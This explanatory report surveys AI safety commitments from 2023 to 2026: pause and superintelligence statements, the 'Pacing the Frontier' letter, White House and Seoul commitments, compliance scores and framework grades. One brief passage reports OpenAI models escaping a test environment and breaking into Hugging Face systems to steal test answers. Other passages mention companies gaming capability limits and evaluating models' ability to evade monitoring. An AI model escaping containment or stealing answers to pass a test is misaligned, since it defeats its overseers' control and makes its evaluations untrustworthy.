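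Neither the organisers nor Axios offered evidence of this kind. ChatGPT alone was probably enough to make governments take up AI in 2023. The letter more likely affected which risks they discussed, particularly the loss of human control, though other warnings may also have contributed. In May 2023 many leading researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

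### The superintelligence statement of 2025

The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025, nine months after R1. This time it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI labs to halt*, described as a hypothetical technology that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity. The prohibition would remain until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done "safely and controllably", and strong public support for it. (The institute's website dates the statement 22 September, a month before its release, so the dates on its pages are not always dates of publication.)

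Unlike the six-month pause, the new prohibition would have no fixed end date and would last until its two conditions were met. The statement did not specify who would decide when they were. Although the text asks for a prohibition, Russell, who signed it, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to The Daily Beast.

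AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported that more than 700 people had signed at the launch, and the count on the institute's website has since reached 134,015. The signatories included Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, former Democratic official Susan Rice and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. Stephen's Lighthouse's *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*, which reposts a newsletter report, noted that no leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or Meta had signed, though an OpenAI researcher, Leo Gao, had.

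### "Pacing the Frontier"

Gao also signed the next appeal, this time with many colleagues. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support work with other countries on technical methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier".

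The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted to have the option. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Two events that summer help explain the timing. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. It warned that systems able to design their own successors (recursive self-improvement) could arrive sooner than most institutions were prepared for. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI paused part of its training in response. This time the labs were reacting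 to their own models, but they still cited rivalry as the reason they needed a government.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved on the first day, with 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total passed 1,200 by the next day and later exceeded 1,300. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz) reproduces an estimate that the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the senior people who signed. xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was absent.

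| | Pause letter, 2023 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 | "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would act | AI labs, or governments if labs refused | Governments, by implication | The US government |
| Request | Stop training models above GPT-4 | Prohibit superintelligence | Develop tools for slowing AI development |
| When it would start | At once | At once | When needed |
| When it would end | After at least six months | After scientific consensus and public support | No end stated |
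| Signatures | 31,810 | 134,015 | Over 1,300 |
| Leading labs that endorsed it | None | None | OpenAI and Anthropic |

OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Altman said the company had also helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI wrote in its endorsement that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. That is close to the OpenAI sentence the institute had quoted back to the company in 2023, and neither gave a date.

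Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, thought the statement played down the danger. He wrote that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of disaster would close it immediately, and would hardly begin by praising better commutes. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. He seems right, but the soft wording weakened the statement considerably. It contains no trigger for slowing down, so a company can support it and change nothing.

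### Responses up to December 2026

The US government already had crude ways to slow AI companies. Nolan reported that earlier that summer, Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had forced OpenAI to delay a full release. The employees wanted a more predictable mechanism that every company could trust to bind its rivals too.

Two months later, on 29 September, Trump gathered the heads of the industry for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety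 Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. More outside scrutiny could help verify a future slowdown, but the accord relies on self-policing, which the July signatories had said competition made difficult.

The international part of the request saw a little more movement. The White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. IFP, a US think tank, recommended using the two countries' talks on AI to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argued in *How to pace the US frontier* for starting with domestic rules. They reasoned that slowing US labs would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less capable.

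Company leaders went further in public than they had in July. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In September, Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and then a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk responded favourably, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time.

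On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). Anthropic had also delayed its next model by six weeks, to January, and was moving more than 100 employees to safety work, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). Amodei asked Congress for legislation that would include speed limits on AI development, but he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

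The delay weakens the claim that no lab can slow down alone, even briefly. Slowing down is easier for the leading company, which can give up part of its lead without falling behind. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model is late for safety reasons or ordinary ones, so it matters whether the evaluators inside Anthropic can see why.

Companies can share a limit only if they measure how advanced a model is in the same way. In 2023 the institute had proposed measuring computation. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed a measure called perplexity and published OpenAI's figures. He wanted developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, among others).

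Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, and a lower score is better. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

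Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, judged that a limit on perplexity would be good but not as good as other proposals. One of their worries was that companies could game it. They said a developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look less advanced than it was.

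Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but found three drawbacks. The first is that loss does not measure anything a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, where it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code.

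Kaplan's examples are OpenAI models, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also scores lower, at 137 compared with 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

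Like Larsen and colleagues, Kaplan thought companies could make their models' loss look worse with almost no sacrifice. He also warned that limiting only pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

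Besides loss, Kaplan proposed tracking a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The combination would be harder to game than loss alone, but also harder for rival companies to measure in the same way. The common limits are still a proposal.

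## The 2023 White House voluntary commitments

Four months after the pause letter, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, none of which required a pause. The companies promised to test their strongest new models, protect them from theft, report on their abilities and label some AI-generated content. Nine more companies signed over the next year. The commitments are worded so loosely that it is hard to tell how well the companies have kept them. In the most thorough assessment, the signers scored about half marks on average.

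### How the commitments came about

In May 2023, President Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to press them on their responsibility for making AI safe. The White House said the companies asked for a second meeting, on cybersecurity. While developing the commitments, officials also consulted 20 other governments, including those of Britain, Japan and India but not China.

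On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to a set of safeguards brokered by the administration, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple launched its Apple Intelligence product and then joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). No Chinese company signed, so DeepSeek had not made these commitments when it released R1.

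ChatGPT probably explains the timing and subject of the commitments. Biden's officials had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" the month before ChatGPT came out, so they would have done something about AI anyway. But that document dealt with matters such as discrimination by automated systems, while the July text covers large generative models and names GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, the models behind OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's chatbots.

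The administration had no clear means of enforcing the promises. White House chief of staff Jeff Zients said it would use "every lever that we have in the federal government", according to KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content*, but an NPR report carried in WFDD's *White House and big tech companies release commitments managing AI* noted that there was no exact outline for holding a company to account. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the think tank's Paul Scharre called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. The White House agreed, calling them a "bridge to government action", and Biden's executive order that October built on them.

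### The eight commitments

The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a document of about three pages. The companies promised to do the following.

1. Red-team new models, using both their own staff and independent experts. The tests should cover help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and social harms such as bias. Each company would also make its testing and safety procedures public.
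2. Share information with other companies and governments about dangerous new abilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Each company would set up or join a forum for this and for developing common standards.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models. Only employees who need the weights for their jobs should have access, and each company should have a programme for detecting threats from insiders.
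4. Reward outsiders who find flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes, or by adding AI systems to an existing "bug bounty" (a scheme that pays people for reporting security holes).
5. Mark AI-generated audio and images with a watermark or a record of their origin, and offer a tool that checks whether a company's own system made a given piece of content.
6. Publish a report (in effect, a system card) with every significant new model, covering its abilities, limitations, safety tests and effects on society.
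7. Prioritise research on the risks AI poses to society. The companies also promised to empower their trust and safety teams, advance privacy and protect children.
8. Develop advanced AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer, and support education about AI.

The fourth and sixth commitments are pledges in the sense used earlier, while the seventh and eighth are closer to principles. A company could hardly break a promise to develop advanced AI for good causes, which all the signers wanted to do anyway. The third was also in the signers' commercial interest, since a company that spends heavily on training a model does not want it stolen.

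Even the firmer promises have many gaps. The first does not specify how long testing should last, how much access outside experts get, or what result would stop a release. The fifth covers audio and images but not text, so it does not apply to the essays and emails ChatGPT writes. It also exempts the default voices of AI assistants. The public announcements made the commitment sound broader. In its September fact sheet, the White House wrote that companies would ensure "that users know when content is AI-generated", without mentioning these exceptions.

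### Which models the promises covered

A scope clause near the top of the July text says that where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives examples of that frontier, including GPT-4. The testing and reporting promises therefore exempted every model on the market in July 2023, including the one behind the paid version of ChatGPT. The pause letter had used the same threshold, and in both cases nobody had defined "more powerful".

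The meaning of "current" is also unclear. If it means July 2023, the promises cover more models every year, because ordinary new models eventually overtake GPT-4. If it means the day a model comes out, they cover only a model that takes the overall lead. A company in second place could then release one improved model after another without the promises requiring it to test any of them. The list of named models makes the first reading more natural, but a company that wanted to avoid the promises could argue for the second.

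For the September signers, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the July clause so that the promises applied to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This made sense for a company like Cohere, whose models were behind GPT-4 and might have stayed outside the original clause for years. It now had to test and report on any model that beat its own previous best.

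The September clause also has gaps. It exempts a small, cheap model that is weaker than the company's flagship, even if the small model reaches far more people. And because the clause says "produced", a company that has trained a very strong model and kept it private could release a weaker one, still better than anything it had sold before, and claim that the promises don't apply.

The September text was also softer in places. Companies would red-team and share information "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", and would give attention to the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". These qualifications are reasonable, but each company decides what is relevant. The original seven companies may never have adopted the new version. A copy of OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* from April 2024 still has the July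 wording.

### How long the promises were to last

In both texts, the companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. The texts give no other end date, so the commitments did not expire when Biden left office. Trump's revocation of the executive order did not cancel them either, because the companies had made them separately from the order.

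The clause does not specify which government's regulations count. A company could argue that a state or European law is enough, or that a law on safety reports ends only the commitment on reports and leaves the other seven in force. The word "intend" also lets a company change its mind, so in practice each company decides how long its commitments last.

### The first year

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reviewed the signers' compliance a year after the first announcement and found it uneven. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed the companies' safety work, thought most of them were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly.

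The bug bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks and other ways of getting a model to help with misuse, and OpenAI's excluded all problems with its models. The White House text gives "unsafe behaviors" as an example of the weaknesses that bounties should reveal. But it also lets a company add its AI systems to an existing bug bounty, and Stein-Perlman conceded that a bounty with large exclusions "arguably complies".

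Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a capability the first commitment lists. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, a possible precursor to self-copying. The apparent lack of self-copying tests is closer to a breach than the bounties are, at least for models that the scope clause covers.

Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, in a single week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Because the commitment sets no minimum for testing, one week of rushed tests may still satisfy it. By the definitions used here, OpenAI bent the promise.

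Grant Fergusson of the advocacy group EPIC complained that outsiders could not check the companies' claims. Even when a company reported thorough red-teaming, he said, nobody outside it knew exactly what it had tested or found.

### Scoring all sixteen companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure compliance systematically. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. The promise on model weights, for example, becomes three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which employees have access.

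The 16 companies could earn a total of 480 points. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, as of 31 December 2024, showed it had met. Press reports and leaks did not count. The team collected key documents for each company, used an AI search service to find more, and checked the results by hand. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, the team assessed the company's flagship model.

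Two of the four authors scored every item separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The team attributes many of the disagreements to the wording of the commitments. If two people who had studied the text closely disagreed on about a quarter of the items, the companies probably did not have a clear idea of what they were promising.

The table gives the results in the first version of the paper. The points are worked out from the percentages that the authors published.

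| Commitment | Points available | Points earned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 48 | 17 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 64 | 32 | 50% |
| Model-weight security | 48 | 8 | 17% |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 32 | 11 | 34% |
| Watermarks and provenance | 64 | 59 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 112 | 72 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 64 | 35 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 48 | 17 | 35% |
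| All eight | 480 | 251 | 52% |

OpenAI came first with 25 of its 30 possible points, or 83%. Anthropic had 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Most of the others scored between 37% and 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The six leaders were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Its members averaged 74%, compared with 39% for the other companies. Companies that signed the commitments that July averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged about 43%. Two extra months cannot account for a gap that large. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments suited the first group's business better, which seems right, since the White House wrote them with companies like OpenAI in mind. Scale AI, for example, mainly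 supplies data and testing, so it had much less to report.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented red-teaming for every risk on the White House's list. They were also the only two to earn the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to their models. Every company earned the point for reporting its models' abilities, which also helps to market them, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

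The watermarking score is inflated. Fourteen of the sixteen companies received full scores, but about half of the sixteen made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. Excluding that commitment lowers the overall average from 52% to 46%.

### Why the average is 52%, 53% or 54%

The three figures come from different versions of the same paper. The first version gives 52.3%, or 251 out of 480 points. The version in a conference's proceedings gives 53.3% in its results, or 256 points, which is five more. Judging from the scores for each indicator, two of the five added points were for sharing information with other companies.

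The other three were for model-weight security, where the original average of 17% meant 8 points out of 48. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had earned two each, Google and Amazon one each, and the other 11 companies none. In the results section of the later version, Wang and colleagues put the average at 22.9%, or 11 points. The three new points apparently all went to Palantir, which previously had none. But the abstract still gives 17%, and both the abstract and the results still list 11 companies with a score of zero, including Palantir.

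The same abstract has the 54%. That looks like a plain mistake, because 256 out of 480 rounds to 53%.

So 53% is the best figure, but the five-point change is small next to the 117 items on which the two scorers initially disagreed. The choice of weights matters more. Public reporting has seven indicators and the reporting of flaws has two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. If all eight commitments counted equally, the first version's average would be 48%.

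### How to read a zero

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. Only the first and sixth commitments include a promise to publish anything, so a company could keep the other six in private and still score badly on all of them.

This matters most for model weights, because a company with excellent defences may prefer not to describe them to potential thieves. Some of the companies that scored zero also mostly don't develop models. Meta, which scored zero too, is a special case because it publishes the weights of its main models and so has less to protect.

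However, the need for secrecy only partly excuses a lack of disclosure. Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider-risk programme, and OpenAI and Microsoft described their secure research environments and access controls. These disclosures gave attackers little help, and the other signers could have published as much. If a company develops valuable models and has disclosed nothing, the public has no reason to assume that it kept or broke the promise.

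A point can also overstate what a company does. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the authors note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI scored 100% for the reporting of flaws, five months after Transformer criticised its bounty scheme because it excluded problems with OpenAI's models. OpenAI may have improved the scheme in between, or the indicators may have been easy to satisfy.

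Companies sometimes overstated how well they had kept their commitments. Meta claimed to have kept the promise on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but only sharing beyond what was already public earned credit. Salesforce cited its bug bounty but got no point because it didn't specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anything. OpenAI and Anthropic might have tested their models just as much without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that each company publish a report six months after making such a commitment, partly so that people can tell what it did differently.

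The evidence stops 20 days before DeepSeek released R1, so the scores describe how companies behaved during the race that followed ChatGPT and cannot show whether R1 made them more careless. Testing that would require scoring the same 30 indicators again with newer documents. Even then, a lower score might reflect the change of government, since companies had less reason to publicize promises made to Biden.

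### The deletion from Anthropic's website

That last possibility came up at Anthropic within weeks of R1. The company had been unusually open about its promises. In late 2024 it launched a web page to track them, which listed 72 commitments, according to MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*. Wang and colleagues singled out the page as an example for other companies because it matched each commitment to what Anthropic had done about it.

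In early March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, reported that the White House commitments had disappeared from the page, which Anthropic had renamed its "Transparency Hub". People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that the missing passages included the promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. Commitments on AI-generated sexual images remained.

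Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in the same thread that the removal was unintentional. He wrote that "This isn't a change in substance" and that the company was working on a fix and still followed the White House commitments.

If Clark was right, the commitments still stood, at least formally. Anthropic had never promised to display them, and taking a promise off a website doesn't withdraw it. But the deletion made the commitments harder to enforce, because when a promise has no penalty and no inspector, outsiders can enforce it only by quoting it back to the company.

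The deletion came to light about six weeks after both R1's release and Trump's inauguration, so the timing doesn't show which of them, if either, caused it. R1 is an unlikely cause, because Anthropic did not cite competition and keeping a line about bias research on a web page would not have slowed the company down. Politics is more plausible, since Trump had just ordered federal agencies to promote AI "free from ideological bias" and several technology companies were removing language about diversity from their websites. But Anthropic left up the commitments on sexual images, which also dated from Biden's presidency, and that is odd if it wanted to erase its dealings with his administration. Clark implied that the cause was a clumsy redesign, which fits the evidence at least as well.

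Anthropic has since posted an archived copy of the page as it stood on 19 November 2024. The current hub, which Anthropic updated on 23 July 2026, still describes how the company is "meeting and working towards our voluntary commitments". Anthropic organised it by theme because the company found that its commitments overlapped. This makes the hub easier to read than a list of 72 promises, but it also makes a missing promise harder to notice.

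## The Seoul commitments and their Paris deadline

The White House commitments set no deadlines, which is one reason it is hard to say who broke them. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 AI companies made a new set of commitments, including a promise to publish safety frameworks before the following summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. DeepSeek released R1 three weeks before that deadline.

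Ten of the 16 companies published a framework, though one initially released only a draft. Far fewer set a limit clear enough for an outsider to tell when a model had crossed it, and Google and xAI later loosened parts of their frameworks.

### What the companies agreed

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, whose core is an if-then commitment. Each company would define thresholds beyond which a severe risk is intolerable, explain how it chose them, and give examples of intolerable situations. It would also describe the safeguards meant to keep its models below those thresholds. If no safeguard could do so, the company would "not develop or deploy" the model at all. This went further than the White House text, which never requires a company to withhold a model because of test results.

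The companies also agreed to continue eight practices, such as red-teaming and protecting unreleased model weights. These match the eight White House commitments almost item for item, so Mistral in France, Naver in South Korea and Zhipu AI in China took on versions of those promises too.

The commitments cover only frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company with weaker models could argue that it had nothing to report. Companies may change their approach over time, but they must tell the public and give their reasons. Quietly weakening a framework would therefore break the commitments.

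Nobody had the job of judging compliance, and there was no penalty for failing. Four more companies joined later: Magic and Nvidia from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page added new signers on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

### Who published in time

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks companies' safety frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list names 12 companies with a framework and six without one. It lists IBM and Samsung separately because IBM only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices such as phones.

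| Company | First framework | On 10 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | In time |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | In time |
| Google | 17 May 2024 | In time |
| Naver | Mid-2024 | In time |
| Magic (joined later) | Mid-2024 | In time |
| Meta | February 2025 | In time |
| G42 | February 2025 | In time |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | In time |
| Amazon | February 2025 | In time |
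| Cohere | February 2025 | Probably in time |
| xAI | Draft 10 February 2025, final version 20 August 2025 | Draft only |
| Nvidia (joined later) | By December 2025 | Unclear |
| IBM | Summary of existing practices | Absent |
| Samsung | On-device AI only | Absent or incomplete |
| Inflection | None by December 2025 | Absent |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None by December 2025 | Absent |
| Mistral | None by June 2026 | Absent |
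| Zhipu AI | None by June 2026 | Absent |
| 01.AI (joined later) | None by December 2025 | Absent |
| MiniMax (joined later) | None by December 2025 | Absent |

METR counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks in December 2025, up from five at the end of 2024. Three of those five, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had published theirs before they signed anything in Seoul, so the commitments cannot have caused those frameworks. The deadline seems to have prompted Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere and xAI to publish, since all six did so in the same month. It is hard to think of another reason why companies in three countries would do that.

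The panic over DeepSeek-R1 began two weeks before the Paris summit opened, but companies continued to publish safety policies. Publishing a policy takes little effort, so this is a weak test of whether rivalry changes what companies do.

The Midas Project (2025), the group that noticed the deletion from Anthropic's website, graded the original 16 signers nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise, including Meta and xAI, though both had published something. Six companies received an F, presumably the six without a full framework. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

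Some of the absentees had an excuse. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed, and IBM was not building models at the frontier. Mistral's excuse is weaker because it competes with the leading American companies and still had no framework in 2026. When it later received a failing grade, Mistral replied that its models are open-weight, so its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Seoul text has no exemption for open weights, and Meta published a framework while releasing its weights openly, though Mistral's way of dividing the work may be reasonable.

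### The Chinese companies

Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original signers. Neither it nor the two Chinese companies that joined later had published a framework by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. DeepSeek therefore did not break any Seoul commitment when it released R1.

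DeepSeek was, however, one of 17 Chinese companies that signed a set of safety commitments from a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024, a month before R1. In a version updated in July 2025, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), companies promise to manage risks throughout a model's life and to set out clearly how they identify and reduce them. They also promise to protect training data from tampering, to monitor the software and hardware their systems run on, and to take "appropriate security and safety measures for open-source initiatives".

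The last promise bears directly on R1, which DeepSeek released without the risk-control system that it runs on its own service. The pledge doesn't define "appropriate", so it is hard to judge whether that release complied, or to show that any company has broken the promise. The institute's grading sheet lists the Chinese pledge as "not applicable" under risk thresholds.

The institute gives DeepSeek an F for its safety framework because DeepSeek has none. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) acknowledged that it scores habits of self-governance that are less common in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated advanced AI when the United States and Britain did not. The 2026 reviewers were less forgiving, and called leaving everything to the government "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. Both points seem fair. Chinese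 regulation can make a voluntary framework less necessary, but outsiders can't learn from it what DeepSeek would do if it found a model too dangerous to release.

### What a usable threshold needs

A company can publish a framework without setting a usable threshold. To be usable, a threshold needs a measurable sign of danger, a measurable standard for the safeguards, and a fixed consequence if the safeguards fall short. For example, a company might promise that once its model can guide a novice through most steps of making a known biological weapon, it will not release the model until fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass the safeguards succeed. An outsider with access to the test results could check whether the company had kept that promise.

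METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks. Nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting a release, and eight have conditions for halting development. Only six companies have all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The Seoul signers agreed to include all three, so by this count only six of the 16 original signers had met their main commitment, even in writing.

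The frameworks' wording is often too vague to apply. Many refer to "meaningful uplift", or significant help to an attacker, without saying how much help is meaningful. Stelling and colleagues found that eight of the 12 companies had almost no numerical thresholds for danger. No company came close to a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse.

In the second version of Google's framework, one threshold was a model that could substantially speed up AI research, "e.g. 2x" compared with the rates of 2020–2024. The third version removes the example of doubling and compares with "historical rates" instead. People could already disagree about how to measure a doubling, but now they would first have to agree on how large a speedup counts and which period to compare it with.

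The signers in Seoul agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A company that couldn't yet do this could have published a provisional number and explained its doubts. There is still a case for leaving some thresholds open, because researchers are still learning how to test for these dangers and a number chosen too early could be too high or too low. A company may also use its framework mainly to organise its own work, and loose wording does less harm there.

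### How independent graders scored the frameworks

The most detailed grading is by Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI. They scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A company could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning its framework never mentioned the subject. One researcher scored three of the groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

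The Future of Life Institute used a similar four-part division but a looser method. Seven outside experts read evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June 2026 and gave each company a letter grade, including companies that had no framework. Axios notes that several of the experts are known for their concern about advanced AI.

| Company | Score, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
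| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F |
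| Mistral | No framework | F |

The percentages are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. A better comparison is with what AI companies have already agreed to do. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best score on every criterion would get 54% overall, three times the median of 18%. The biggest gap is in governance, where that company would score 75% and the median is 20%. Most companies hadn't promised to appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor, though neither step is difficult in the way that measuring the dangers of a new technology is.

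Both gradings put Anthropic and OpenAI first, but they differ on Google and Meta. Stelling and colleagues counted only commitments in a company's framework, and Meta described its threat scenarios more concretely. Google used phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which earned little credit. The order in the middle of the table is therefore not very informative. G42's third place also needs a caveat because SaferAI helped write its framework.

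Like the White House scores, these grades depend on what companies disclose, so they cannot show whether a company keeps its commitments. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, so a company could earn points for a precise threshold even if the threshold was far too high.

### xAI's draft and its replacement

On the day of the deadline, xAI (2025) published a framework marked "draft". It would apply only to "future models not currently in development", although the Seoul commitments cover all of a company's frontier models. This exempted Grok 3, which xAI released a week later. The company said it planned to release an updated version within three months, which would have been by 10 May.

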